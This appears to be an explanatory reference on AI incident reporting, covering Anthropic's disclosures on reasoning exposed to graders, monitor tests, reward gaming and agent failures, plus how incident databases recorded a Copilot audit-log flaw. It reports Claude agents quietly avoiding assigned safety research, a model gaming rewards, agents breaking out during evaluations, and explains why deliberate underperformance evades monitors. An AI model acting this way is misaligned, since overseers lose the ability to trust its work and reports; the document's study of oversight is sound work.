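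Checks made after failures like these can reveal only part of what happened. Anthropic kept transcripts in the contractors' case, so it could go back and look for misuse, but it had no monitoring record of the agents on the cluster. Researchers could give new agents the same instructions and watch what they do, but that would show how such agents usually behave, not what the original one intended.

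### Model reasoning exposed to graders

Anthropic also disclosed a lapse that may have made its monitors less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and companies try to keep the grader from seeing it. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score, which would make the reasoning less reliable for monitors that check it for signs of trouble.

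Anthropic found that errors had exposed the reasoning in some training episodes. In the passage that thezvi quotes, it gives these estimates:

| Model | Share of episodes with exposed reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The 2.7% is a lower bound, and new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%, according to an article on the trading site Webull. There is reason to be cautious about that target because Anthropic admits it previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks and then found more.

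Anthropic had accepted part of this risk in April, when it disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security in its risk update on Mythos Preview. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but "reflect a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". That is a clearer condition for revisiting a decision than most companies publish, and it helps guard against normalization of deviance if someone checks it whenever a more capable model arrives.

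Anthropic responded to the errors in April by freezing changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilding the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat, and reinstated each one only after staff had fixed it. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

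Researchers can measure the damage from exposed reasoning by giving a model a secret side task and seeing how often a monitor catches it. SHADE-Arena is one such test. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes that the exposure substantially reduced monitors' ability to follow Mythos Preview's reasoning, and that the SHADE-Arena results reflect this. Anthropic found no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful to what drives the model's behaviour.

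A poor score on such a test is a useful warning that a monitor misses things it needs to catch. The score doesn't prove that the exposure was the cause, because Mythos Preview also differed from earlier models in other ways, including capability. The cleanest test would be to train the same model again without the leak and compare the two, but that would be very expensive.

A good score, meaning that a test found no evidence of unfaithful reasoning, is harder to interpret and only mildly reassuring. Researchers can check a model's reasoning against a side task they planted, but in ordinary use they usually have no independent way to know what the model was trying to do. A model that has learned to leave something out of its reasoning can therefore look much like one that leaves nothing out.

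Anthropic can undo some training errors if it notices them early. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began gaming its rewards. While training Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found that a bug was teaching the model both to misbehave and to report the misbehaviour, so it restarted from an earlier point. If Anthropic discovers a leak after finishing a model, it can only retrain the model, replace it or rely less on its reasoning.

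Outside review has had limits too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, but they can't search the training records for leaks the company has missed.

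### Poor work on safety research

A model can also weaken oversight by doing poor work on the research meant to improve it. In one example from the August risk report, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. The agents improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and nobody noticed until someone read their notebook three days later. thezvi thinks Claude's reluctance was understandable, given how dangerous the results could be, but that it should have refused openly. The researchers would then at least have known that part of the work wasn't getting done.

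Manual review was enough to find these refusals, but deliberately poor work on tasks that a model attempts would be harder to catch. For example, a hypothetical model might complete 20 of every 100 difficult coding tasks when it tries and 12 when it secretly holds back. It would then fail 88 tasks instead of 80, so only about 8 of the 88 failures would be due to holding back. A monitor that examined a single failure would usually be looking at an ordinary one. Comparing results across many matched tasks would reveal the lower success rate, but it wouldn't identify which attempts the model had deliberately spoiled.

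### Accepted in advance or discovered afterwards

| Failure | What people knew beforehand | What changed | Can outsiders check the change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit deletion | Replit knew it used one database for everything | Separate databases, from July 2025 | Yes, with an account |
| Kiro interruption | Permissions were broader than Amazon expected | Peer review for production access | No |
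| Railway deletion | Documentation said backups disappear with the disk | Delayed deletion | Yes, with a disposable database |
| Break-ins during tests | Anthropic knew it didn't monitor most evaluations, but not that the internet was open | Isolation and live monitoring, by 31 August 2026 | Only people with inside access |
| UK test | Testers had turned internet access on | No internet access as standard | Mostly through the institute's own reports |
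| False police tip | Anthropic used live webpages | Live access suspended, October 2026 | No |
| Unmonitored agents | Anthropic had disclosed incomplete coverage | Wider monitoring and blocking | No |
| Exposed reasoning | Anthropic disclosed training errors in April | New controls, with a target below 0.1% | Only through Anthropic's later figures |

Only a few of these weaknesses were clearly accepted in advance. The UK institute chose to allow internet access, and Anthropic disclosed its incomplete monitoring and the training errors it considered tolerable. The open connection in the cybersecurity tests and the Claude agents' silent refusals were discovered later. In several other cases, the company knew about a general weakness but hadn't foreseen the particular failure. Anthropic, for example, stated in April that it didn't monitor most evaluations, and learned in July what its models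 had done in them. A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, but a fixed date for reviewing the monitoring gap might have prompted it sooner.

Anthropic gives the most precise dates for its response. It began reviewing transcripts and stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. But outsiders can test only the changes at Replit and Railway, because those companies changed a product that customers use. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic's internal controls is METR's new investigation of the break-ins. Under an initial eight-week agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

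## What incident databases record

Companies publish postmortems only when they choose to, so anyone comparing failures across companies has to rely on public collections of reports. Two of the main collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD. Neither has a field for whether the maker knew of a weakness before the incident, or for who accepted that weakness. A fix may appear in the text of an entry, or in AIID as a separate response, but often only if someone has publicised it.

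### How a report becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report (a published source such as a news article or court filing) to AIID, and editors classify what it describes. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, and harm or near harm. If several reports cover one event, editors attach them all to the same incident. They may classify a separate event with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm as a "variant". A weakness that hasn't yet led to such an event is an "issue". Editors would probably classify Cowork's missing records as an issue.

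For each incident, the editors record a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. They also list the developer, the deployer, whoever was harmed and the systems involved. Several classification schemes, described in the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, add labels. One scheme's "Known AI Technical Failure" category covers failures that analysts can identify from public reports, whether or not the maker knew about them beforehand.

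According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Two OpenAI models sort AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events. They then sort the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the summary and the other fields from three of the articles. It also compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to find duplicates.

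AIM adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the model writes the summary once, when the entry is created. A postmortem published a month later therefore won't normally change the summary, and the OECD warns that late articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. AIID's editors can update an entry at any time, but they don't have to add notes on later developments.

### The Copilot audit log flaw

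Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise a company's files. When it opens a file for an employee, the audit log is supposed to show which one. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that the log didn't always show this. He was testing a feature of Pistachio's own product and reported the problem to Microsoft immediately, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

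Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, although Microsoft's tracker still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August. On 14 August it said it had no plans to disclose the flaw to customers.

Microsoft also declined to assign a CVE number. It first said that it assigns these "when customers need to take action to stay protected", whereas this fix would reach everyone automatically. Korman objected that this wasn't Microsoft's policy. About a year earlier, according to heise online's *AI assistant*, the company had promised CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. Microsoft then replied that it had rated this flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that the second reason fits the policy, but disagrees with the policy.

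The fix didn't repair the logs that Copilot had already left incomplete. A hospital might need an old log to show who had opened a patient's file, and a company might search one to find out what a departing employee had read. Customers therefore did have reason to act, by treating logs from before 18 August with caution, but they could do so only if somebody told them. Microsoft's rule on CVE numbers may be reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't send its customers a notice, and Korman reports no other reason.

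Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman describes the log as empty, while heise online describes an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that content was missing from the log entries for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's file storage service. If that is right, an investigator might still see when an employee used Copilot, but not which file Copilot opened.

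Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had already disclosed the problem. According to heise online, he did so in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. If it was the same fault, Microsoft left it in place for most of a year after a public demonstration, then fixed it about six weeks after Korman's report. It is unclear from either account whether someone at Microsoft saw the demonstration and decided the flaw could wait, or whether word of it never reached the right team.

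### The flaw in both databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists the flaw as *Incident 1218*, and the OECD's AIM lists it as *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*.

| | AIID | AIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Korman's post | Six news articles from 20 and 21 August 2025 |
| Summary | Attributes claims with "reportedly" and "allegedly" | Model-written, states claims as fact |
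| Date | 4 July 2025 | Only the dates of the articles |
| Company | Microsoft, as developer and deployer | Named only in the text |
| Who was affected | Copilot's business customers and organisations that rely on audit logs | "Business" |
| Type of problem or harm | Security vulnerability | Economic, reputational and rights harms |
| Status | Incident | Incident |
| Fix | In the description, with the date | In the summary, without a date |
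| Notice to customers | Description mentions no notice and no CVE number | Summary mentions no notice |

Two of AIM's six articles have the same headline, so the six are not all independent accounts. AIM's "incident" label is also questionable. According to the model's explanation, no specific harm had been described, which would suggest a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Under AIID's current guide, a vulnerability that nobody has exploited would generally count as an issue. Still, there is a good case for calling this an incident, because customers relied on records that were missing, whether or not a thief exploited the gap.

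The AIID date is the day Korman noticed the problem. Atherton and McGregor prefer the date when harm began, which was at least 11 months earlier if Bargury had found the same fault. The entry's machine-assigned labels list the cause of the risk as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional", so they don't record a company's decision to keep a fault it knew about.

The entries do poorly on the four questions this reference asks of each case:

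| Question | AIID | AIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did Microsoft know at launch? | No answer | No answer |
| Did it document the weakness where users would see it? | Partly: it reportedly didn't notify customers of the flaw | Partly: the same |
| Why did it accept the weakness? | No answer | No answer |
| What caused a review? | Korman's report | No answer |

Korman's post, which AIID links to, describes the 2024 disclosure and gives Microsoft's reasons for not assigning a CVE number. But users can't search AIID for incidents in which the maker had an earlier warning. The 2024 disclosure also doesn't show whether Microsoft knew of the weakness before release, because Copilot was already on sale by then.

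In *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, the AI Incident Database (AIID) invites companies to explain what happened, why, and what they have done to repair the damage and prevent a repeat. The Copilot entry has no response from Microsoft, which had decided not to tell its customers about the problem. The guide defines responses broadly enough that an editor can also record a fix or a regulator's investigation without the company's help.

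The OECD has planned something similar, with reports that people would submit directly to AIM. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for these reports, seven of them mandatory. According to Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, a developer could use such a report to describe what it had done to stop or reduce the risk. In December 2026 the OECD was still developing the submission process.

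### What investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. In an agent incident, the chain can include design choices, the circumstances of use, and the agent's own errors in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues identify the information an investigator needs to tell these apart:

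- **Activity logs** contain the prompts, the outside content the agent read, its reasoning and its actions. They should also cover the software around the model, such as filters.
- **System documentation** includes the exact version and a log of changes. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the system itself so that they can rerun the incident.
- **Tool information** covers what each tool could reach, how the agent got access to it, and any errors it produced.

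Ezell and colleagues found that AIID and AIM contained none of these, because both databases depended on information that was already public or volunteered. In the Copilot case, the customer's activity log failed. Microsoft's change log might show when the fault began, and so how far back customers should distrust their records. If Microsoft kept internal records of which files Copilot had fetched, those might fill some of the gaps.

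A CVE number would have alerted customers but not given investigators this information. EchoLeak, a different Copilot vulnerability that could expose confidential data, did get a CVE number, but according to Ezell and colleagues, the public notices didn't explain why the agent had obeyed an attacker's instructions.

A year later there was still no reporting standard for security incidents involving agents. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to propose what one should include. The items they add are changes to the agent's memory, whose permissions the agent was using, and how much autonomy it had, both by design and in practice at each step. The record of autonomy may be the most useful for questions of oversight, because it could show whether a person, an automated reviewer or nobody had approved the action. Neither database has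 a field for autonomy. AIID's October 2026 guide has a tag for agent systems and encourages editors to link to important documents such as technical postmortems, but has no field for logs or permission settings.

Some companies now share more than they did in 2025. Anthropic, for example, shares information with particular customers through its Compliance API transcripts and with one evaluator, METR, through an agreement. But incident databases get only what someone later publishes.

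The logs may also have been deleted by the time anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers could arrange for it to keep none of them. The Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip after 81 days. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, Anthropic might no longer have had the record.

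Complete logs can contain personal data and trade secrets, so there are good reasons not to publish them. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate what a company should store from what it should disclose. An incident database could still record whether the logs exist and who has examined them.

### Why counts can't give a failure rate

Incident databases don't supply the number of failures or the number of times people used the product, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

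AIM can include only what news outlets report, so the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats AIM's data as a reflection of media coverage. AIM's total is also uncertain, because the OECD's methodology page gives its daily count as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another. AIID accepts other sources, but Atherton and McGregor expect it to overrepresent prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language reports.

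The databases also leave out flaws that companies fix without announcing them. If Korman had said nothing, Microsoft could have fixed the Copilot flaw without either database recording it. Both list the flaw as one incident, although it may have affected many file accesses at many companies.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) leaves out most near misses because it usually excludes cases in which a built-in safeguard worked. It includes a near miss if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a fraudulent transfer. If auto mode's reviewer lets an agent delete a customer's database, AIID may record the deletion as an incident, but it normally won't record the same command if the reviewer blocks it. Researchers therefore can't use AIID to calculate how often a safeguard fails, because they also need to know how often it worked.

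Other industries deliberately collect reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses near-miss reporting among other features of these systems. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that European aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with protection from punishment for people who report. By contrast, legal duties to report AI incidents mostly concern harm far more serious than an agent's narrowly avoided mistake.

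Usage figures alone wouldn't be enough to compare how often agents cause harm, because the press covers a larger share of some agents' incidents than others'. Suppose a famous coding agent causes 20 harmful incidents in a million sessions and the press covers half of them, so a database has 10 entries. A less famous agent causes 5 in 100,000 sessions and the press covers one. The famous agent has ten times as many entries. Dividing entries by sessions gives 10 per million for both, although the less famous agent actually causes harm two and a half times as often.
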